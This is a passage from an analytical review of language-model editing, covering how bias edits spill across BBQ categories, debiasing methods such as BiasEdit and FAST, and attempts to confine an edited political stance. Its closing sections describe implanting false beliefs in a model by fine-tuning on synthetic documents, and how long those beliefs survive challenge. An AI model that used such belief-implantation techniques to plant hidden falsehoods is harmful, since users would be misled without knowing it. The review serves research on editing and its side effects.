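The questions were deliberately ambiguous ones from BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes an example in which the text contrasts a rich and a poor part of a neighbourhood, and the question is which group uses drugs. The right answer is that one can't tell from the text. Chen, Huang and colleagues defined the bias score as the percentage of answers other than "unknown" or an equivalent.

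On Llama 3 8B, ROME and fine-tuning raised the average score in several categories unrelated to the edit. For instance, a ROME edit about gender also raised the scores for race, religion and sexual orientation. In-context editing had far less effect.

The size of the spread is very uncertain, because each average comes from five edits and the published charts give no exact values. On Llama 3, the standard deviation across the five edits reached 15 points for ROME and 22 for fine-tuning, though some of ROME's were below 2. If the five edits were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 27 points either side of the average for a standard deviation of 22, and about 19 points for one of 15. The standard deviations on Mistral 7B were smaller, at most 8 points for ROME and 10 for fine-tuning.

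The tests also seem to have been short. The smallest deviations are consistent with each question being worth about 4 points, which implies around 25 questions per category. The evidence is therefore enough to show that one edit can spread across categories, but not to rank the categories or estimate the effect of an average edit.

### Prejudice or a lost "unknown"

A higher bias score does not necessarily mean more prejudice. An edited model that blamed men and women equally often, without evidence, would get the worst possible score for gender even though it favoured neither stereotype. As with the moral edits, the change could be an answer bias, in which the edited model answers "unknown" less often.

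The design of the edits makes this quite likely. Each edit changed the answer to one question from "unknown" to the name of a group, and Chen, Huang and colleagues drew most of their material for the edits from BBQ itself. An edited model could have learned simply to name someone when it sees a question of this kind, and that would carry over easily from gender to religion. It is less obvious why a stereotype about women should teach a model anything about Muslims or Jews, though the model might also learn from a single stereotype to speak like a prejudiced person.

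BBQ's official score takes the direction of the errors into account:

$$s = (1 - a)(2q - 1),$$

where $a$ is the share of ambiguous questions answered with "unknown" and $q$ is the share of the remaining answers that follow the stereotype. Suppose a model answers "unknown" 80% of the time and follows the stereotype in three quarters of its other answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues' score is then 20, and the official score is 0.10. If an edit makes the model answer "unknown" only half the time and choose between the groups at random otherwise, their score rises to 50 while the official score falls to 0. If the edit instead leaves the "unknown" answers alone and makes every other answer follow the stereotype, their score stays at 20 while the official score doubles to 0.20.

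Even the official score mixes the two effects. If the share of "unknown" answers fell from 80% to 50% and $q$ stayed at three quarters, the score would rise from 0.10 to 0.25 even though the model's preference between the groups had not changed. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* also points out that a model that always abstains shows no bias on this score. Reporting $a$ and $q$ separately would solve the problem.

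BBQ has a second set of questions, in which the text does supply the answer. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), which tests several ways to reduce bias, reports accuracy on both sets. A model that had only stopped saying "unknown" should still answer the second set correctly, while a strongly prejudiced one might name the stereotyped group even when the text gives a different answer. Chen, Huang and colleagues report results only for the ambiguous questions.

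Two control edits would help separate the explanations. One would replace "unknown" with an answer that goes against a stereotype. The other would replace "unknown" with a specific answer to a question unrelated to social groups, such as which of two parcels is heavier. If these edits raised the bias score as much as a stereotyped edit does, the model's lower tendency to answer "unknown" would explain the spread. Nobody seems to have published such a control, or a repeat of either this test or SEESAW-CF on models from 2025 or 2026.

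Even lost abstention would do harm, because a model that names a culprit without evidence can hurt whoever it names.

### Editing stereotypes out

Editing can also aim to remove a stereotype. In an early study, Yan and colleagues used ROME to make Llama 2 7B prefer the milder sentence of a pair. Single edits succeeded 95.8% of the time and left 97.4% of answers to unrelated prompts unchanged. But those prompts came from CounterFact and did not concern the edited group, so they did not test for spillover where it is most likely.

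The edits also depended heavily on wording. The edited sentence became more likely than every rewording of the stereotype in 94.6% of cases. All three rewordings of the edited sentence were more likely than every version of the stereotype in only 5%. Requiring this of all three is a strict test, but the result suggests that ROME mostly raised the probability of one particular sentence.

Yan and colleagues reported that the effect spread to other kinds of stereotype, but this result is also hard to interpret. After a series of ROME edits against racial stereotypes, the model preferred the milder sentence in 34% of pairs about gender and 34% of pairs about professions. However, the test included only pairs in which the unedited model preferred the stereotype, so the score started at zero and any disturbance to the model could only raise it. A model that chose at random would have scored about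 50%.

After many edits, a badly damaged model can look almost unbiased because it may be choosing at random. On CrowS-Pairs, another collection of paired sentences, ROME lowered the preference for stereotypes from 66.9% to 47.5%, close to the ideal of 50%. But the model's score on WinoGrande, a reasoning test with two possible answers per question, also fell from 69.1% to 50.1%, about what guessing would give.

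*BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents an editing method designed for stereotypes. Like MEND, it uses editor networks, which are trained to make a stereotyped sentence and its opposite equally likely while keeping the probability of a meaningless sentence the same. For example, "girls tend to be more soft than boys" should become as likely as the same sentence with "determined" in place of "soft", while the probability of the version with "fish" should not change.

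On Llama 3 8B, editing reduced the share of pairs in which the model ranked the stereotype higher from 72.3% to 49.2% for gender, from 65.0% to 53.5% for race and from 60.9% to 51.1% for religion. The figures also show a clear loss of language ability, though Xu and colleagues describe the effect as small to none. After the gender edits, the rate at which the model ranked a meaningful sentence above a meaningless one fell from 95.8% to 82.4%, which roughly quadrupled its error rate. On Mistral 7B, the loss was about 9 points each for gender and race and almost nothing for religion.

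They also replaced the key words with synonyms to see whether the debiasing still worked. For Llama 3, the three scores on the synonym test are within 0.01 of those on the original test, which points to a copying error. For Mistral, the gender score rose from 48.2% to 58.2% after the edit, so the model showed more bias on the synonyms than it had before.

### Whether debiasing stays with one group

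Xu and colleagues trained their editors on a mixture of stereotypes about gender, race and religion, so their results can't show whether editing one kind affects another. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested this in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* by applying four methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They targeted one kind of bias at a time and scored all four kinds (gender, race, religion and profession). Only one method, BiasEdit, edited weights, while the others changed the prompt or the model's internal activations.

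Their main measure combines bias with language ability:

$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS}\cdot\frac{\min(\text{SS},\; 100-\text{SS})}{50}.$$

SS is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotype, and LMS is the percentage in which it ranks a meaningful sentence above an unrelated one. The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of 160 experiments. The score for untargeted biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of evaluations.

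These figures pool all four methods, so they show the risks of debiasing in general more than those of editing. A lower combined score also doesn't necessarily mean more prejudice, because the score depends on coherence too. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 scores 72, the same as a less biased but less coherent model with an LMS of 80 and an SS of 55. Religion showed both the largest improvements and the largest harms, but its test had only 78 examples, so a few changed answers could move the score considerably.

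BiasEdit lowered the preference for the targeted stereotype in 72.5% of its runs, more than any other method, but its results also varied the most. Chand and colleagues counted any decrease as a success, even one that took the model past 50 into the opposite preference. BiasEdit also produced the three largest reductions in untargeted stereotypes. In one of them, LMS fell by more than 20%, so at least some of this apparently helpful spread may have been the result of damage to the model.

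Some researchers want debiasing to spread. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) strengthens neurons that help a model recognize biased content, and reports that the benefit extends to kinds of bias and groups not covered by the questions used to find the neurons. The method works while the model is running, without editing its weights. For a developer who wants a fairer model overall, a broad effect is better than a change confined to one stereotype, provided the model can still tell a stereotype from a true statement about a group.

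*Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debiased models retain true facts about social groups. A method that makes "mom" and "dad" equally likely everywhere would also make a model as likely to say that a dad gives birth as that a mom does. The researchers had GPT-4 write commonsense facts about the stereotyped groups, checked the facts by hand, and measured how many of the model's answers stayed the same after debiasing.

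On BERT, an older and much smaller model, ROME preserved 97% of the facts related to gender but barely reduced the bias, from 60.3% to 60.0%. MEMIT did little better. Their high retention is almost uninformative, because an edit with no effect would preserve every fact. Chen, Li and colleagues' method, FAST, adds a small trained network to one layer and leaves the original weights unchanged. It reduced the bias in BERT to 51.2% and preserved 96% of the facts.

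FAST was less precise on Llama 2 7B. It reduced the preference for stereotypes from 66.3% to 55.7%, and the improvement carried over to reworded stereotypes, but it also changed about one in five of the model's factual answers about the groups. The published percentages suggest that the test of factual answers used only a few dozen facts. The usual measure of language ability fell by only 2 points, so it barely reflects this loss.

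## Attempts to confine an edited opinion to its issue

To confine an edit to one issue, a method has to distinguish that issue from everything else the model associates with the same name. ROME can't do this when the name comes first, because it acts before the model has processed the issue. Researchers have tried moving the edit to a later token, storing it outside the weights, freezing neurons that several political topics share, and training on documents that describe the new belief in context. Most of the tests used facts, so any estimate of how well these methods would work for opinions rests partly on inference.

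### Moving the edit past the issue

In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) edit at the last token of the relation, which is usually the last token of the prompt. By then the model has read both the subject and what is being asked about it. In "What is Harris's opinion on gun control?" the edit would come after "gun control", so the key would no longer be the same for every question about Harris.

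They chose this position by repeating causal tracing with the noise added to the relation instead of the subject. In GPT-2 XL, restoring a single internal state at the last relation token recovered an average of 2.23 percentage points of the right answer's probability, compared with 0.06 or less at any other position. They also checked which words the hidden state at this token favoured in each layer. Words that suited the relation, such as names of languages after "is a native speaker of", accumulated up to about layer 36 of 48, so their method, RETS, edits layer 36.

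The new position has its own problem. At the last relation token, keys for the same question about different subjects had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, while keys for rewordings of one question had only 0.39. An edit there could easily spread to other people and still miss some rewordings. To limit the spread to other people, Liu and colleagues collected the keys of 20,000 other factual prompts in a matrix $K_r$ and added them to the keys that the edit should protect. The fraction of the change that reaches another key $k'$ becomes

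$$\frac{k_*^T\left(C + K_rK_r^T\right)^{-1}k'}{k_*^T\left(C + K_rK_r^T\right)^{-1}k_*},$$

where all the keys now come from the end of the relation.

They also extended CounterFact with questions about other properties of the edited subject. Relation-specific locality is the percentage of these questions on which the edited model still gives its original answer a higher probability than the edit's target. For example, after an edit that changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese, the ROME version of GPT-2 XL named Shanghai Shenhua as his club, while the RETS version still named FC Barcelona.

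On 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, relation-specific locality was 61.3% for MEMIT and 79.3% for RETS. The unedited model scores 100% because the test uses its answers as the standard. The next table comes from a larger comparison, with 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL and 2,000 to GPT-J. It includes fine-tuning with a limit on how much the weights could change.

| Model | Method | Efficacy (%) | Rewordings (%) | Same question, other subjects (%) | Other questions, same subject (%) |
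|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Limited fine-tuning | 99.2 | 47.8 | 70.6 | 74.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | RETS without protected keys | 100.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | Limited fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.4 | 80.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-J | RETS | 100.0 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
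| GPT-J | RETS without protected keys | 100.0 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 |

In GPT-2 XL, RETS scored roughly twice as high as ROME on relation-specific locality, but about 25 points lower on rewordings and 7 points lower on other subjects. It also reduced the fluency score of the model's text from 626.8 to 577.4, though the score was 626.1 when RETS was used without the protected keys. On zsRE, RETS edits succeeded 83.5% of the time, compared with 99.8% for ROME edits.

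RETS compares less well with limited fine-tuning than with ROME. In GPT-J, limited fine-tuning had better locality of both kinds and almost the same efficacy, and RETS was clearly better only on rewordings. The protected keys come from CounterFact, the collection used for the test, so RETS might protect other subjects less well on new material.

Liu and colleagues tested only facts. Stances would be harder to separate, because two questions about Harris's stances may differ only in the name of the issue, while a question about Messi's club looks very different from one about his native language. If keys for different people remain similar at the end of a question, keys for different issues probably do too. Protecting the keys for questions about Harris's other stances might help. Otherwise, RETS could reduce the damage to those stances while increasing the damage to other politicians' stances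 on gun control, which ROME disturbs less.

### Keeping the edit outside the weights

In SERAC, the external memory of Mitchell and colleagues, a scope classifier $g$ estimates the probability that a new question $x$ falls within the scope of each stored edit $z$. SERAC takes the edit with the highest probability, $z^*$, and answers as follows:

$$\tilde{f}(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) < 0.5 \\ h(z^*, x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) \ge 0.5. \end{cases}$$

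Here $f$ is the original model and $h$ is a smaller one, trained to answer as if the edit were true.

The faster version of the classifier turns the edit and the question into two vectors and uses the negative squared distance between them as the log of the probability that the question is in scope. A question counts as in scope when the squared distance is at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A slower version processes the edit and the question together. Both versions are trained on pairs of edits and questions labelled as in or out of scope.

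This design avoids the shared-key problem because the classifier reads the whole question, including the issue. Edits also can't overwrite each other, and deleting an edit from the memory removes its effect.

But the classifier makes most of its mistakes on closely related questions. In a fact-checking test, it correctly excluded 99.3% of unrelated claims but only 70.6% of claims that resembled the edit. In one such case, the edit concerned American football results from 1995 to 2018 and the claim covered 1995 to 2017. These mistakes are likely to produce wrong answers. On a set of difficult factual questions, the classifier wrongly included only 3.3% of closely related ones, but the smaller model could answer just 4.2% of those questions correctly.

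If a stance classifier had the same error rate as the fact-checking one, about three of a politician's ten other recorded positions would be exposed to the edit. The error rate could be much lower for stances, since "gun control" and "trade" are easier to tell apart than two date ranges. A current language model would probably also classify scope far more accurately than the small networks of 2022.

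Someone would still have to decide what a better classifier should learn. Mitchell and colleagues could label a question about Boris Johnson's office as in scope when an edit made him prime minister, because the answer follows from the edit. For an edit to Harris's stance on gun control, the working standard is that her reasons are in scope and her other stances are not. A question about what she has done to reduce shootings could be either, since a full answer might cover both gun laws and policing. Moving the 0.5 threshold doesn't help with such questions, because raising it will exclude more of her reasons and lowering it will include more of her other positions.

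In-context editing, which puts the edit in the prompt, also leaves the weights unchanged. Yao and colleagues compared SERAC and the in-context method IKE with ROME and MEMIT on editing facts in GPT-J.

| Method | Same question, other subjects unchanged (%) | Other facts about the subject unchanged (%) | Subject under another name (%) | One further step of inference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 93.6 | 78.9 | 37.4 | 50.9 |
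| MEMIT | 97.2 | 86.8 | 27.7 | 52.7 |
| SERAC | 98.9 | 99.5 | 17.8 | 5.5 |
| IKE | 35.6 | 84.1 | 88.8 | 55.4 |

SERAC had the best locality and by far the fewest ripple effects. IKE did best when the question used another name for the subject or needed a further step of reasoning, but it often changed answers about other subjects. Yao and colleagues attribute SERAC's poor results on related questions to both the classifier and the limited ability of the second model. The absolute figures depend heavily on the test questions. For example, ROME preserved 78.9% of other facts about the subject in this test, but only 48.5% in Liu and colleagues' test on the same model.

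SERAC's locality also fell sharply, to 39.2%, when the edited statement appeared before a question about someone else, compared with 60.5% for MEMIT. The classifier probably recognized the edited statement and passed the whole prompt to the second model. A news article that mentions Harris's position on guns before turning to another senator could cause the same mistake.

Researchers have tried both scope classifiers and in-context editing on opinions, but the tests show little about how these methods affect closely related opinions. SERAC succeeded in editing a small chatbot's sentiment, but the test included no closely related topics. The moral test by Ripa and Davies used a measure that barely changed under any method. Cao and colleagues tested eight methods on politicians' stances, but neither a scope classifier nor in-context editing was among them, so their results don't show how either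 would perform on a politician's other issues.

### Freezing neurons that topics share

A model's own political views can also shift together during ordinary fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the responsible neurons (components of key vectors). They used about 6,000 questions on crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer.

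For each topic, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on the left-leaning answers and another on the right-leaning ones. They ran both copies on the same text and calculated the root mean square difference in each neuron's activity over all the tokens in the answers. They selected the 5% of neurons with the largest differences. They classed neurons selected for all six topics as general political neurons and the rest of each topic's selection as topic-specific.

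General neurons made up about 4.35% of all neurons and topic-specific ones about 0.65%, so nearly nine in ten of the neurons selected for any one topic were selected for all six. This overlap is far too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the neurons are political. The score doesn't adjust for how active a neuron normally is, so very active neurons could rank highly after any fine-tuning. Repeating the procedure with pairs of non-political answers, such as formal and informal ones, would test this. The label "topic-specific" is also loose, because it covers neurons selected for as many as five of the six topics.

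To see what the two groups of neurons did, Zhang and colleagues used activation patching, copying the activity of selected neurons from a right-leaning fine-tuned model into the original model while it wrote. GPT-4o mini labelled each reply as left-leaning (−1) or right-leaning (+1), and the model's score for a topic was the average of these labels. The unedited Llama 3.1 8B leaned left on every topic, with scores from −0.21 on science to −0.78 on race and the economy.

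Patching the general neurons moved the model to the right across the topics. Patching the neurons for one topic mainly changed the model's stance on that topic, with small shifts on the others. The pattern held in four models with 3 to 8 billion weights, though the published charts don't give exact values. This is the most direct evidence that part of a model's stance on one issue can change separately from its stances on other issues. However, the shifts may be smaller in ordinary conversation, because the prompt asked for a reply with a political leaning and the labels had no neutral option.

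Their remedy, InhibitFT, freezes the general neurons' outgoing weights during fine-tuning and lets the rest of the model change. They measured the spread from a topic $j$ to the other five as

$$R_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i \neq j}\left(S_i - S_i^0\right)^2},$$

where $S_i^0$ and $S_i$ are the scores on topic $i$ before and after training. The table averages $R_j$ over the six topics, using the published score for each one.

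| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | InhibitFT | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 35 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the reduction as about 20%. For three of the models, that figure matches the absolute drop in the score (about 0.20), and the proportional reduction is larger. Even so, most of the spread remains. A score of 0.42 for Llama 3.1 8B means that about 21 in every 100 answers on an untrained topic switch from left to right. The reduction also varied by topic in this model. Freezing the neurons halved the spread from crime (0.85 to 0.43) but barely reduced the spread from science (0.55 to 0.51).

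Freezing the same number of randomly chosen neurons didn't help, so the choice of neurons matters. But selecting the top 25% of neurons for each topic instead of the top 5% raised the spread from crime in Llama 3.1 8B from 0.43 to 0.70. The researchers suggest that the larger selection separates general and topic-specific neurons less precisely. Yet it should still include all the neurons frozen before, so the spread should not have returned if it came mainly through them. Perhaps the edit spread in another way once fine-tuning could no longer change so many of the topic-specific neurons.

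All of this concerns fine-tuning, so we can only infer whether it would help with ROME. The closest equivalent would be to stop ROME from changing the weights attached to the general neurons. ROME's update is a column vector times a row vector with one entry per neuron, so this means setting the row's entries for those neurons to zero. If $u$ is the resulting row, the fraction of the edit that reaches another key $k'$ is $(u k') / (u k_*)$.

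For two questions that name Harris before the issue, $k'$ equals $k_*$ and the fraction is still 1, whichever neurons are frozen. Freezing neurons therefore can't solve the problem that caused most of the damage in Cao and colleagues' test. It might reduce spillover where the keys differ, for example between the model's own views on gun control and on policing, because those questions can have the issue as their subject. Another obstacle is that most of the political neurons were in the models' top layers, while ROME usually edits much earlier ones.

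### Training on documents instead of editing directly

The remedies so far are meant to limit how far an edit reaches. Slocum and colleagues were mainly interested in the opposite problem, that an edited model often repeats a new fact without using it. For each of 24 false claims, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim was true, including background and consequences. They then implanted the claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B by three methods.

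The first method was a system prompt, chosen as the most effective of 20 written by another model. The second was AlphaEdit, with each clause of the description turned into a separate edit. The third was fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with the description, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents contain about 20 million tokens, so this is not a small, targeted intervention and counts as model editing only in a loose sense.

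To measure generality, the researchers asked questions that depended on the claim without mentioning it. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and document training usually produced answers that fitted the claim, but AlphaEdit mostly did not. Giving AlphaEdit more versions of each clause did not consistently improve the results.

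AlphaEdit may have failed partly because it was built to edit single facts, not whole descriptions. Many clauses in a description are likely to share a subject, and MEMIT, a closely related method, did badly when a batch contained many edits to one subject. Slocum and colleagues also found it hard to make each clause short enough to edit and still clear on its own. These problems matter for opinions because a stance with its reasons has the same form as these descriptions, with one person, a position, and several votes or speeches that support it.

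The methods also differed when the claim was challenged. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted and AlphaEdit models tended to give up the claim. Document-trained models mostly kept it, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. One model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text about it.

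A reversed political stance contradicts a lot of text about one person but no basic law of nature. The study's false claims about recent events were similar in this respect, and document training implanted them well, which is some reason to expect the method to work on recorded stances. However, none of the 24 claims was a stance or a moral judgement, and Slocum and colleagues say they did not test normative beliefs.

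Document training also made models bring up the implanted claim where it was irrelevant. One claim was that a drug for the nerve disease ALS had shown strong trial results and won unanimous approval. A model trained on that claim could mention the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web text and marking the synthetic documents with a prefix during training each reduced such mentions, but they remained somewhat more common than in the original model. The comparison did not include AlphaEdit or prompting, so it doesn't show whether those methods cause fewer such mentions than document training.

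These mentions are a narrow kind of spillover. Slocum and colleagues counted any reference to the claim's subject, true or false, and did not check whether the model's beliefs about other subjects had changed. A model trained on documents about Harris and guns might bring up guns when asked about her trade policy and still report that policy correctly.

A change in her other positions would be more serious, and a deeper new belief could make such a change more likely. In one experiment, researchers generated the same number of documents from varying numbers of different prompts. Models trained only on paraphrases of the description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but used the claim much less in related tasks. Variety seems to connect a claim to more of what the model already represents, and the claim can then affect the model's answers on distant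 topics. The model that learned the inverse cube law also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

An editor wants a change to a fact to spread to related facts. With an opinion, the connections that link it to its reasons also spread the edit to other issues. Documents that reverse Harris's stance on gun control have to explain why she holds the new one. If they say that she distrusts the state, a model that has learned this should also expect her to be wary of police powers. The edit would then meet the working standard's requirement about reasons but fail its requirement about other issues. AlphaEdit may avoid this failure only because it doesn't give the model a reason from which other opinions could follow.

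Unlike a bare edit, documents can state the limits of a change. Slocum and colleagues used their long descriptions partly to settle consequences that a single sentence leaves open, such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of the year. A description of Harris's new stance could likewise say that her views on policing and trade are the same as before, and give a reason for opposing gun control that is unrelated to either. The questions that Cao and colleagues already ask about a politician's other issues would be enough to test this, if put to models trained on such documents with and without the added limits.
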